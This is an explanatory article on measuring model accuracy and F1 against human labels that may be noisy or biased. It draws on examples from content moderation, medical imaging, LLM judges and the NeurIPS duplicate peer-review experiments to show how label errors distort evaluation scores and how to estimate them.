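# Measuring a model against human decisions: accuracy and F1 when the human labels are noisy or biased

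## Comparing a model's decisions with human decisions

Automated systems now make many decisions that people used to make alone, such as whether a post breaks a platform's rules or whether an X-ray shows arthritis. To evaluate such a system, researchers usually run its model on items that people have already judged and count how often the model's decisions match the human ones. They summarize the counts in a single figure, most often accuracy or F1 (both defined below). Readers tend to take that figure as the share of cases the model gets right.

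Accuracy and F1 scored against human decisions measure agreement with people. That agreement is guaranteed to equal correctness only if the people were right every time. Where they were wrong, the model loses credit for being right and gains credit for making the same mistake. The *reference label* is the human decision against which an evaluator scores the model's output. The *true answer* is the correct decision, where one exists, whether or not anyone has recorded it. Medical researchers have started to choose their wording more carefully for the same reason. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) notes that current reporting guidance prefers "reference standard" to "ground truth" when labels can be uncertain.

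Researchers score models this way in several fields:

- In content moderation, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, scored AI models against their own team's rulings on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky.
- In medical imaging, many evaluations of chest X-ray software use a radiologist's reading of the same X-ray as the reference, according to *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, which used CT scans instead.
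- In scientific publishing, developers of AI reviewers compare the model's verdicts on papers with the accept-or-reject decisions of human reviewers.
- Where language models grade other models' answers, the grader itself needs checking: *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared its automated grader with the majority vote of three senior physicians.

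How closely a model matches human decisions can determine whether its results are used. The moderation system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how common rule-breaking content is. Its operators release an estimate only once the model's labels agree closely enough with the majority votes of human reviewers.

### The confusion matrix and the metrics

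Suppose moderators have ruled on 1,000 comments and labelled 200 of them violations. The *base rate*, meaning the share of items whose reference label is positive, is then 0.20. A model flags 250 of the comments, and 150 of those flags fall on comments that the moderators also called violations. These numbers are enough to fill in the *confusion matrix*, the table that sets the model's decisions against the reference labels:

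| | Moderators: violation | Moderators: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 150 true positives (TP) | 100 false positives (FP) | 250 |
| Model passes | 50 false negatives (FN) | 700 true negatives (TN) | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The traditional names of the confusion matrix cells can mislead here, because "true" and "false" mean only that the model did or did not match the moderators. A "false positive" may well be a violation that the moderators missed.

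All the usual metrics come from these four cells.

| Metric | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all items on which model and label match | (150 + 700) / 1,000 | 0.85 |
| Precision | Share of the items marked positive by the model that are positive in the reference | 150 / 250 | 0.60 |
| Recall | Share of the positives that the model marks positive | 150 / 200 | 0.75 |
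| Specificity | Share of the negatives that the model marks negative | 700 / 800 | 0.875 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 300 / 450 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | (0.75 + 0.875) / 2 | 0.81 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what the two marking rates would give by chance | (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) | 0.57 |

(Medical papers usually say "sensitivity" for recall.) Most of these are simple shares, but F1 and kappa need a little more explanation.

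The harmonic mean of precision P and recall R is 2PR/(P + R), which here is 0.90/1.35, or 0.67. Writing P and R out in terms of the cells turns this into

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

and so the 700 true negatives play no part in it. F1 also depends on which answer counts as "positive". If the task were to find the acceptable comments, the same decisions would give 1,400/1,550, or 0.90. Some researchers therefore report *macro-F1*, the average of the two, which is 0.78 in this case. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* did so because the answers met its grading criteria less often than they missed them.

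Kappa starts from the agreement that two raters would reach if their decisions were independent. The model flags 25% of the comments and the moderators flag 20%. By chance alone, both would flag 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of the comments and both would pass 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, so they would agree on 65%. They agree on 85%, which is 20 points above chance out of a possible 35, so kappa is 20/35, or 0.57. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

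The same set of decisions therefore gives figures from 0.57 to 0.875, and choosing among them also means deciding which errors matter.

### Why agreement can differ from correctness

Scoring the moderators in the example against the model instead would swap the values of precision and recall but leave accuracy, F1 and kappa unchanged. Those three formulas don't depend on which party is right, so an evaluator who reads them as measures of the model's quality is also assuming that the moderators' labels are correct.

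To see how much that assumption matters, suppose the moderators missed 40 real violations and got everything else right. The confusion matrix is the same whether the model flagged all 40 or missed them all. In the first case they are counted among its 100 "false positives", and in the second among its 700 "true negatives".

| | Score against the labels | Against the true answers, if the model caught the 40 | Against the true answers, if the model missed the 40 |
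|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.625 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

If just 4% of the comments are labelled wrongly, a measured F1 of 0.67 could correspond to a true F1 of 0.78 or 0.61, and labelling more comments in the same way would not show which is correct.

Regulators of medical tests have long dealt with this problem. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) covers the case where a manufacturer can compare a new test only with an older, imperfect one. If the two agree poorly, the new test may be worse or better than the old one, and the guidance states that there is "no statistical solution" for telling which.

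The guidance works through an invented study of 220 people whose true condition is known. The new test and the older test agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. They are both right on 204 people and both wrong on seven. On the nine people where they disagree, the new test is right eight times, so it is correct on 212 people in total, or 96.4%. The agreement and accuracy figures are close only because the seven shared mistakes, which count as successes, happen to offset the eight correct results that count as failures. The gaps are larger for recall and specificity. Scored against the older test, the new test has an apparent recall of 90.9% (40 of 44), but it detects 86.3% of the people with the condition (44 of 51). Its apparent specificity is 97.2%, and its real specificity is 99.4%. When the comparison test is imperfect, the FDA asks manufacturers to report the same calculations as "positive percent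 agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity".

Some AI researchers are similarly careful. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' outputs, defines its accuracy as "agreement with the supplied labels" except where a human has corrected them. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compared three such judges with a single human annotator on 200 answers to questions about medical images. With no third label to settle disputes, it describes a judge that disagrees with the annotator as "differently calibrated rather than demonstrably wrong". *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, puts a number on the problem. It estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are right, so a model could score much above that only by reproducing the labellers' mistakes. (The estimate rests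 on 197 clips that one listener checked. The best model scored 86.13%, so the ceiling is not yet in its way.)

Changing the reference labels can also change a study's conclusion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once unaided and once with help from an AI classifier. They scored the answers against the labels in a public repository, and then against those of a *panel*, several raters whose labels an evaluator combines. The panel consisted of one board-certified radiologist and two radiology residents.

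| | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy with AI help | Statistically significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels, 50 images | 60.4% | 65.3% | Yes |
| Panel labels, 27 images | 78.4% | 80.8% | No |

The two rows differ in their images as well as their labels, because the panel judged 23 of the images indeterminate and the main analysis left those out. Of the 27 images that remained, 21 were positive, so a student who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%. The second row therefore doesn't show the students' real ability. Still, the apparent benefit of the AI depended heavily on the reference. Baltay and colleagues had trained the classifier on labels from the same repository. If the repository misses some cases of disease, the classifier may learn to miss similar ones, and a student who repeats the error gets a point when scored against those labels.

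### Noise and bias in the labels

Human labels go wrong in two ways that call for different treatment. *Label noise* is error or variation that would change if another rater, or the same rater on another day, made the decision. For example:

A moderator at the end of a long shift approves a comment that threatens another user. A colleague would have removed it, and so would the same moderator the next morning.

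*Label bias* is error in a consistent direction that most raters share:

Most of the moderators remove a friendly insult, common in one dialect, because they mistake it for abuse. Ten more moderators with the same background would remove it too.

The 40 missed violations in the earlier example could be slips, in which case a second moderator would catch most of them. But if most moderators fail to recognise that kind of violation, a second moderator would usually miss them too.

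If three raters are each wrong on 10% of comments and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8% of comments, because at least two raters must be wrong about the same comment. If all three are wrong on the same comments, the majority vote is wrong on 10%, and adding more raters who make the same errors would not lower that rate.

Noise can also be detected, because raters who make unrelated errors disagree with one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese benchmark for medical answers, had two physicians judge the same 911 items, and they agreed on 75.6% of them (kappa 0.51). If every item has a true answer, at least one physician was wrong on each of the remaining 24.4%, but their agreement on the other items doesn't show that they were right. For the Bluesky posts, two members of the research team labelled each post independently and reached a kappa of 0.81,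 with a third settling disagreements. That is good evidence of low noise, but much weaker evidence that the team had no shared misreading of Bluesky's rules. Majumdar and colleagues report a best F1 of 0.60 on randomly chosen posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system, but these scores measure agreement with the team's labels.

A model's average agreement with human readers can stay the same even when many of the readers' labels change. Olayinka compared one fixed AI system with five readers who had marked cell nuclei in breast-cancer images under two conditions, one of which showed them an algorithm's suggestions. The AI agreed with the readers 54.7% of the time in both conditions. Yet in 19.6% of the 5,188 reader-nucleus pairs, the reader agreed with the AI under one condition and disagreed under the other. The average barely changed because 515 of these switches went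 one way and 503 the other. Some of the switches may not be noise, since the suggestions may have changed readers' minds.

Disagreement also doesn't always mean that someone has made an error. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) distinguish objective features from subjective ones in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide to checking automated graders of AI transcripts. Whether a software tool ran successfully has a true answer, and one careful annotator may be enough to record it. Harmfulness and tone need several raters, who will often disagree, and some items may have no true answer.

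For that reason, evaluators have to decide first what their labels stand for. The next sections cover the remaining steps in order: measuring the noise, choosing a metric, working out how label errors have affected the score, checking for bias, and comparing the model with human raters. They then apply those steps to a published comparison between an AI reviewer of research papers and human reviewers.

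## Deciding what the human labels stand for

When a radiologist marks an X-ray as showing a tumour, the label is a factual claim that can be wrong. When someone marks a joke as offensive, the label is one person's opinion, and others can disagree without anyone being mistaken. When a conference committee accepts a paper, the label records an event, so a model that predicted "accept" was right even if the paper was poor.

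Some labels allow more than one of these readings. An evaluator can use a committee's decisions to test whether a model can predict what the committee will decide or whether it can recognise good papers. The calculation is the same for both, but a high score is evidence of good judgement only to the extent that the committee accepts good papers.

### What 80% accuracy means under each reading

Suppose a model matches the human label on 80% of items.

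If the labels report facts, the model's real accuracy could be higher or lower than 80%, as with the moderators' missed violations. On yes-or-no items whose labels are right 90% of the time, its real accuracy could range from 70%, if the model repeats every wrong label, to 90%, if it repeats none. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) work through a similar case in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* and point out that an evaluator can't recover the true score without assuming something about how often the model and the raters err on the same items.

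If the labels are opinions and the evaluator compares the model with one rater at a time, 80% accuracy means that a randomly chosen rater would agree with the model four times out of five. Whether that is a good score depends on how divided people are. If they split 80/20 on every item, no model can do better. If they split evenly on an item, any answer matches a random rater half the time, so an expert scores no better than random guessing. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same point about medicine and other fields where the reference is a majority label, and where an expert may score no better than a random labeller when certainty in the labels is low.

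If the labels are events to forecast, they can't be wrong (clerical errors aside), and 80% is the model's real success rate. The evaluator still has to ask how hard the events were to forecast. If the committee rejects 75% of papers, a model that always predicts rejection is 75% accurate. And if some decisions depend on which reviewers happened to get the paper, a model that sees only the paper can't predict them all.

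### Objectivity and equanimity

Resnick and colleagues consider a company that wants a language model to find comments that break its rules. The model matches the majority vote of a human panel on 80% of comments. They would ask about two properties of the task before concluding that the model isn't ready.

*Objectivity* means that each item has a correct answer, whatever the raters think. *Equanimity* means that a wrong decision does the same harm whether the item was obvious or borderline. When radiologists check a scan for a tumour, objectivity holds because the tumour is either there or not. Equanimity holds for the patient, because a missed tumour is just as dangerous if most radiologists would also have missed it. Equanimity may not hold for the hospital, which could face more legal trouble for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that 60% would have.

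Content moderation is harder to classify. A company can assume its written policy settles every case, so that when raters disagree about whether a post is "dehumanizing", some of them have missed the right answer. Or it can treat a post that 90% of raters call dehumanizing as more dehumanizing than one that 60% do.

The answers lead to a decision tree, which fits in a table:

| Does each item have a correct answer? | Are obvious and borderline errors equally harmful? | What to score the model against |
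|---|---|---|
| No | Doesn't matter | Each rater separately, then average the scores |
| Yes | No | Each rater separately, then average the scores |
| Yes | Yes, and someone has recorded the true answers | The true answers |
| Yes | Yes, but nobody has recorded the true answers | No method has a theoretical justification |

Forecasts belong in the third row, since the event itself supplies the answer.

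Some experimental evidence suggests that people don't treat all errors alike. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed 225 people the output of invented classifiers that sorted shoppers' requests into those for laptops and those for jackets. Three of the classifiers had the same accuracy, 73%, but made their mistakes on different requests. One erred on easy requests, such as "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too", another on difficult ones, and the third on requests that nobody could classify, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". The harder the requests a classifier got wrong, the more accurate people thought it was. This finding is about perception, so it matters more for a product that depends on its users' trust than for a tumour detector.

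The second row of the table is the weakest part of the scheme, and Resnick and colleagues call it a pragmatic choice. Scoring against individual raters penalizes errors on obvious items more heavily. If 95% of raters agree on an item, the right answer scores 0.95 and the wrong one 0.05, a difference of 0.90, while on a 60/40 item the difference is only 0.20. But an evaluator who cares more about obvious errors may not want those exact weights. The method also rewards the wrong answer when most raters miss a fact. If only 30% of radiologists can see a certain tumour, a model that finds it scores 0.3 and a model that overlooks it scores 0.7. A hospital that has biopsy results should use them, whether or not it accepts equanimity.

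### Why score against one rater at a time

The evaluator computes accuracy or F1 against each rater's labels separately, then averages the results. A shortcut for accuracy is to credit the model on each item with the share of raters who agree with it.

Resnick and colleagues prove that, if the labels are opinions, a model's score against one randomly chosen rater is an unbiased estimate of how well the model suits the population. Averaging over more raters reduces the variance of the estimate. The proof requires the raters to be representative of the people whose opinions matter, and no scoring method can correct for raters who are not.

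A majority vote gives a different number. In their simplest counterexample, 60% of people would call every comment a violation, 40% would not, and the model flags everything. A random person agrees with the model 60% of the time. The score against a panel depends on the panel's size:

| Raters on the panel | Model's expected accuracy against the majority vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
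| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

With a large enough panel the model looks almost perfect, although two people in five still disagree with every decision it makes.

A mix of clear and contested items is more realistic. Suppose 95% of people agree on 500 of 1,000 comments and people split 60/40 on the other 500. Two models each differ from the majority on 200 comments, Model A only on contested comments and Model B only on clear ones.

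| | Accuracy against the majority view | Average accuracy against individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (differs on contested comments) | 80% | 73.5% |
| Model B (differs on clear comments) | 80% | 59.5% |
| A model that always matches the majority | 100% | 77.5% |

Either model could have produced the company's 80%. Model A is within four points of the best possible score against individuals, while Model B makes 200 decisions that nearly everyone would reject.

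Majority voting can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose 45% of the comments are ones that 95% of people would remove, and the other 55% are ones that 60% of people would keep. A model that removes everything agrees with a random person about 65% of the time, and a model that keeps everything agrees about 35% of the time. But measured against the majority vote of a very large panel, the model that keeps everything scores 55% and the model that removes everything scores 45%.

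Individual labels also have a drawback, because raters sometimes misread a comment or click the wrong button, and the model then loses credit for disagreeing with the mistake. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes can bias their score. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to separate one person's inconsistency from real differences between people, which a majority vote mixes together. Its algorithm uses patterns across all raters and items to infer each rater's stable opinion of each item, treating the recorded label as a noisy version of that opinion. It then compares the model with the inferred opinions, one rater at a time. An evaluator can apply the adjustment to any standard metric. Gordon and colleagues tested it on three social computing tasks and two classic machine-learning tasks, and Papenmeier and colleagues describe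 the resulting drop in reported performance as drastic for some of them.

### Raters who would accept either answer

Even a careful rater's label can leave out part of the rater's opinion. Suppose 100 people must answer yes or no to the question "Is this comment toxic?", and 60 answer yes. All 100 might be sure of their answers. Or 30 might be sure that it is toxic, 10 might be sure that it isn't, and the other 60 might find both answers reasonable and split evenly when they have to choose. In the second case, 90 would accept the label "toxic" and 70 would accept "not toxic". A platform that removes comments when at least 80% of people would accept the label "toxic" should remove this one in the second case and keep it in the first, but the recorded labels are 60 to 40 in both.

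Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition *rating indeterminacy*, in which a rater considers more than one answer correct because the item lacks context or the question is vague. They prove that an evaluator can't work out the raters' full opinions from single-answer labels unless the instructions cover what to do when several answers fit. They also tested nine commercial language models as judges of other models' outputs on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by their agreement with single-answer labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing sets of acceptable answers.

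The choice of labels could change the judges' rankings a great deal. In an earlier version of the study, which had eight models, Guerdan and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small seventh on a toxicity task when they scored the judges against single-answer labels. Mistral Small came first when they used sets of acceptable answers instead.

This comparison rests partly on an assumption about the human raters. The existing datasets contained only single-answer labels, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a rater who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values taken from the language models. These varied widely, from 0.1 to 0.53 on a task about the fluency of summaries. The experiments therefore show how badly single-answer labels could mislead an evaluator, but the effect in practice depends on how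 often real raters would accept both answers, which the datasets don't record.

The remedies take comparatively little effort. An evaluator can add a "Maybe" option and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable, or ask them to mark every answer they would accept. If single-answer labels already exist, collecting both kinds of answer for a small part of the dataset may be enough. In the experiments, 100 such paired ratings worked almost as well as full information.

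### When there is a fact but no record of it

The last row of the decision tree has no recommended method. Resnick and colleagues think this situation is uncommon, because objective facts usually become known eventually and obvious errors usually do more harm. That seems optimistic for medical imaging, where many evaluations of chest X-ray software rely only on a radiologist's reading. Resnick and colleagues advise obtaining the true answers for at least a sample of items, for instance from biopsies or long-term follow-up.

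Without such a sample, the score can be far too low. Resnick and colleagues simulated a classifier that is right 99% of the time and raters who err on 20% of positive items and 30% of negative ones. The classifier agreed with a single rater on only 74% of items, and with the majority vote of five raters on 88%. Even with the most reliable raters they simulated, it agreed with a single rater on only 94% of items.

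Larger panels bring the score closer to the truth here, but they don't always rank models better. In another constructed example, one classifier is ten points more accurate than another:

| | True accuracy | Agreement with one rater | Agreement with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger classifier | 74% | 61.52% | 63.14% |
| Weaker classifier | 64% | 61.44% | 63.31% |

Labels from one rater rank the two classifiers correctly, while labels from three raters rank them incorrectly. This doesn't show that one rater is enough, because the margins are tiny and, in a similar example with a different scoring rule, the order reverses only in a very narrow range of conditions. More worryingly, the stronger classifier's ten-point lead shrinks to less than a fifth of a point under both methods. Most of that lead comes from items that only 54% of raters label correctly, and labels so close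 to random can hardly reflect it.

### The case for majority votes and adjudicated labels

There is a good argument for combining raters when labels report facts. Voting removes most slips, and in the simulation above, going from one rater to five closed more than half of the gap between the measured score and the true one. If a company's policy settles every case, the company can also argue that the 40% who misread it are wrong and that a model should get no credit for agreeing with them.

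In adjudication, raters who disagree discuss the item, or a senior reviewer decides it. This can correct a misreading that most of the raters share, which a majority vote would keep.

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) responds to researchers who want to minimize disagreement and fix the datasets. It calls that approach "a gross oversimplification" because disagreement can come from the data and the context as well as from the annotator, even in tasks that seem objective. An adjudicator can correct a careless annotator. But if a post is ambiguous without the conversation around it, an adjudicator who sees only the post is also guessing, and the final label doesn't show that it was a guess.

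Labels can remain uncertain even when there is a correct answer, as in the diagnosis of skin disease. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions from three photographs. It distinguishes *annotation uncertainty*, which better training or more annotators can reduce, from *inherent uncertainty*, which remains because the photographs don't contain enough information. Adjudication generally can't resolve inherent uncertainty, because dermatologists who talk until they agree still have only the same photographs.

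Stutz and colleagues therefore replaced the single reference label with a range of plausible ones. They fitted a statistical model to the dermatologists' ranked lists of diagnoses, drew 1,000 versions of the reference from it, and scored the classifiers against each. For one patient, the leading diagnoses were hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Two of the classifiers would have been correct against the single label "hemangioma". Across the 1,000 versions, the one with both diagnoses among its top three guesses always matched the leading diagnosis, while the one that left out melanoma did so in 70% of them.

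At least a quarter of the cases had significant uncertainty about the leading diagnosis. Across the draws, a classifier's accuracy varied by up to four percentage points, which could matter when comparing classifiers with similar accuracy. The size of the effect depends on how much the evaluator trusts the annotators, and Stutz and colleagues reported results for a range of trust levels because they could not determine the right one. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty on average, but for many patients even the risk level remained uncertain.

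## Measuring how noisy the human decisions are

To measure label noise without knowing the true answers, an evaluator can have people decide the same items twice and count how often the two decisions differ.

### Deciding the same items twice

1. Draw a random sample of the items on which the evaluator will score the model. A sample of difficult items would overstate the noise.
2. Repeat the whole process that produced the labels. If each label is the majority vote of three people, three new people have to vote. If a committee discusses each item, a second committee has to discuss it too.
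3. Keep the two rounds apart. Nobody in one round should see the other round's decisions or know which items are duplicates.
4. Compare the share of items on which the rounds disagree with the share that chance would produce. Two rounds that each say yes to a share p of the items at random would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them.

The sample has to be fairly large. If the real disagreement rate is 23%, a sample of 100 items measures it to within about eight percentage points, and a sample of 400 measures it to within about four.

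### The NeurIPS experiments

The organisers of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, have twice followed this procedure with whole reviewing committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, describe the larger experiment, which they ran as chairs of the 2021 conference. They picked 10% of the submissions at random and made a copy of each. They assigned each duplicated paper twice the usual number of reviewers and two area chairs, the senior reviewers who lead the discussion and recommend a decision, then split these people at random between the two copies. The committees did not know about the experiment, and the copies carried the ID numbers of withdrawn submissions to hide them. The papers' authors did know, and the organisers asked them to answer each set of reviews separately.

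Cortes and Lawrence ran the first version as chairs in 2014 and revisited its results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | 19.2–32.6% | 20.2–25.8% |
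| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The 23.0% and 50.6% figures for 2021 both come from the same 203 papers, on which the two committees disagreed. The first is 203 divided by all 882 papers, and the second is 203 divided by the 401 acceptances that the two committees made between them. Committees reject most papers and agree on most of the rejections, so the overall disagreement rate is much lower than the rate for accepted papers. A paper that one committee rejected had only a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other.

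The 2021 disagreement rate depends on how one counts withdrawals. Authors withdrew 118 of the duplicated papers after seeing the first reviews, and the 23.0% figure counts these as agreements although no committee decided them. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) excludes them and finds 203 disagreements among 764 papers, or 26.6%. Some authors put more effort into defending the copy with the better reviews. In 50 cases they replied only to the reviews of that copy, but only two of those papers were accepted, so these cases can explain very few of the 203 disagreements.

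The area chairs in the 2014 experiment knew which papers were duplicates, so Cortes and Lawrence can't rule out that the chairs treated those papers slightly better. The experiment's confidence interval is also wide. The results of the two experiments are consistent with each other, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that reviewing had become noisier as submissions grew more than fivefold.

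Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. Area chairs in 2021 could mark a recommendation as one that might move up or down. If a narrow acceptance and a narrow rejection count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. After announcing the decisions, the organisers showed the chairs the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. The chair said the paper could have gone either way in 48% of the responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

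Committees that reach the same decision can have different reasons for it. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared the two sets of reviews for duplicated papers that the conference accepted. Only one in eight claims from one committee's reviewers had an exact match in the other committee's reviews, and only one in three came up there at any level of detail.

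### Estimating the noise from one round of reviews

Few organisations can afford to run their whole process twice. Huang's paper, from October 2026, estimates how often two committees would disagree from a single round of public reviews. It uses 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. The method has three steps:

1. Split the scores into quality and noise. The model treats each score as the paper's underlying quality plus an error particular to the reviewer, rounded to the conference's rating scale. Differences between reviewers of the same paper indicate the size of the errors. Quality accounted for between 38% and 58% of the variance, depending on the year.
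2. Fit a rule that predicts a paper's acceptance from the average and spread of its scores.
3. Simulate two new committees for each paper, apply the rule to both sets of scores, and count the disagreements.

With the number of reviewers that ICLR actually used each year, the simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers.

Huang then checked the method against NeurIPS 2021, using the 2021 ICLR model and adjusting its acceptance rate to match. With four reviewers, the usual number for NeurIPS papers, the simulated committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers, compared with 26.6% in the experiment, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. With three reviewers, the estimate was 24.0%, which is statistically compatible with the experiment.

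One likely reason for the shortfall is that ICLR publishes only final scores, after reviewers have read one another's comments. Huang cites a study in which disagreement between ICLR reviewers fell by roughly 9–10% after the authors had replied. The model can't distinguish reviewers who agree because a paper is good from reviewers who have persuaded one another. It therefore attributes both kinds of agreement to the paper, even though a second committee would have a different discussion.

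The simulation also assumes that committees with the same scores always make the same decision, but real area chairs sometimes depart from the scores. When Huang made the simulated decisions partly random, disagreement between four-reviewer committees rose to 25.7%, close to the experimental result. That version treats everything the rule fails to predict as chance, so it probably overcorrects. Differences between the two conferences may also matter, and the data don't show how much each cause contributes.

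The 2014 results contain a similar discrepancy. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variance in a score reflected quality that all reviewers recognised and half reflected the individual reviewer's opinion. If so, the average scores of two separate groups of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75. The real committees' averages correlated at 0.55. (Cortes and Lawrence compare this figure with a predicted 0.50, but their model implies 0.50 for two single reviewers.) Reviewers seem to agree more with others on their own committee than with reviewers on the other committee.

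For the same reason, a check inside one committee can miss the problem. Huang split groups of four ICLR reviewers into pairs and found that the pairs' scores led to different decisions on 29.6% of papers, almost exactly the 29.4% the model predicted for committees of two. But both pairs had taken part in the same discussion. An evaluator whose raters confer should therefore treat such an estimate as probably too low, and duplicate at least a small sample if possible.

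### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every item has a true answer of yes or no, that each of two raters is right with the same probability a on every item, and that their errors are independent. They agree if both are right, which has probability a², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)². The agreement rate A is therefore

A = a² + (1 − a)²,

and solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

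The NeurIPS 2021 committees agreed on 77% of papers, so a = (1 + √0.54)/2, or about 0.87. (The other solution, 0.13, would mean raters are usually wrong.) The "true answer" here means the decision most such committees would reach, which may not be what the paper deserved.

| Agreement between two raters | Estimated accuracy of each |
|---|---|
| 95% | 97% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 77% | 87% |
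| 70% | 82% |
| 60% | 72% |

When two raters agree on most items, each rater's estimated error rate is a little over half their disagreement rate, because the two are rarely wrong about the same item.

These estimates are optimistic. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question with a true answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 23% of items, their average error rate is therefore at least half that, so their average accuracy is at most 88.5%, whatever one assumes about their errors. The formula's 87% is close to that maximum. The disagreement rate doesn't give a similarly useful minimum, because both raters could be wrong on many of the items where they agree.

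*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves an upper limit on the average accuracy of annotators in larger groups. The proof assumes that annotators are at least as likely to be right on items another annotator got right as on items overall. If pairs of annotators in a large group agree 77% of the time, the limit is close to √0.77, or 88%.

**Unequal classes.** The formula assumes that raters are equally accurate on positives and negatives. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) derives the agreement rate without that assumption, and it then depends on the accuracy for each class and on how common the classes are. For two raters with the same recall r and specificity s, whose errors are independent within each class, and a share π of truly positive items,

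A = π[r² + (1 − r)²] + (1 − π)[s² + (1 − s)²].

Suppose 20% of comments are violations, and each of two moderators catches 60% of the violations and correctly passes 91% of the other comments. They agree on 77% of comments, so the simple formula gives an accuracy of 87%. This is close to their real accuracy of 85%, but far above the 60% of violations that each moderator catches. More generally, if some items are harder than others and the raters err independently on each item, the simple formula overestimates their average accuracy.

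**Discussion between raters.** People who confer before recording a decision will agree more often, whether or not they become more accurate. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites research in which grant reviewers' scores generally moved closer together after discussion, while the meeting changed whether a proposal qualified for funding in only 10–13% of cases. Studies summarised in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research* found that panel discussion reduces disagreement among reviewers without making the final score more reliable. If panel members agree on 95% of items after a meeting, the formula would put their accuracy at 97%, even if another panel would have decided many of the items differently. The evaluator should use the marks that raters gave before they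 talked, or compare separate panels.

**Errors that all the raters share.** Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. The committees would agree perfectly but could be wrong about every paper. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, likewise distinguish *reliability*, whether a measurement is repeatable, from *validity*, whether it is correct. The section on biased labels covers methods for finding shared errors, which agreement between raters does not reveal.

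### Asking the same person twice

Two raters can disagree because they hold different opinions or because one or both decide inconsistently. To separate these causes, an evaluator can ask a rater to label some items again after a delay, a method called *test-retest*.

Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, measured how consistently one of them labelled webcam pictures of Mount Fuji. That person had sorted the pictures by how visible the mountain was, as "Perfect", "Clear", "Cloudy" or "Obscured", and these labels served as the reference for a larger group of labellers. About three months later, the same person relabelled 232 of the pictures and gave 54% of them a different label.

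Most of the inconsistency was between similar classes. Of the 161 pictures given one of the four classes both times, 94% stayed within one class of the original label. When Bible and colleagues merged the classes into "Good" (Perfect or Clear) and "Poor" (Cloudy or Obscured), 89% of the 161 stayed in the same group.

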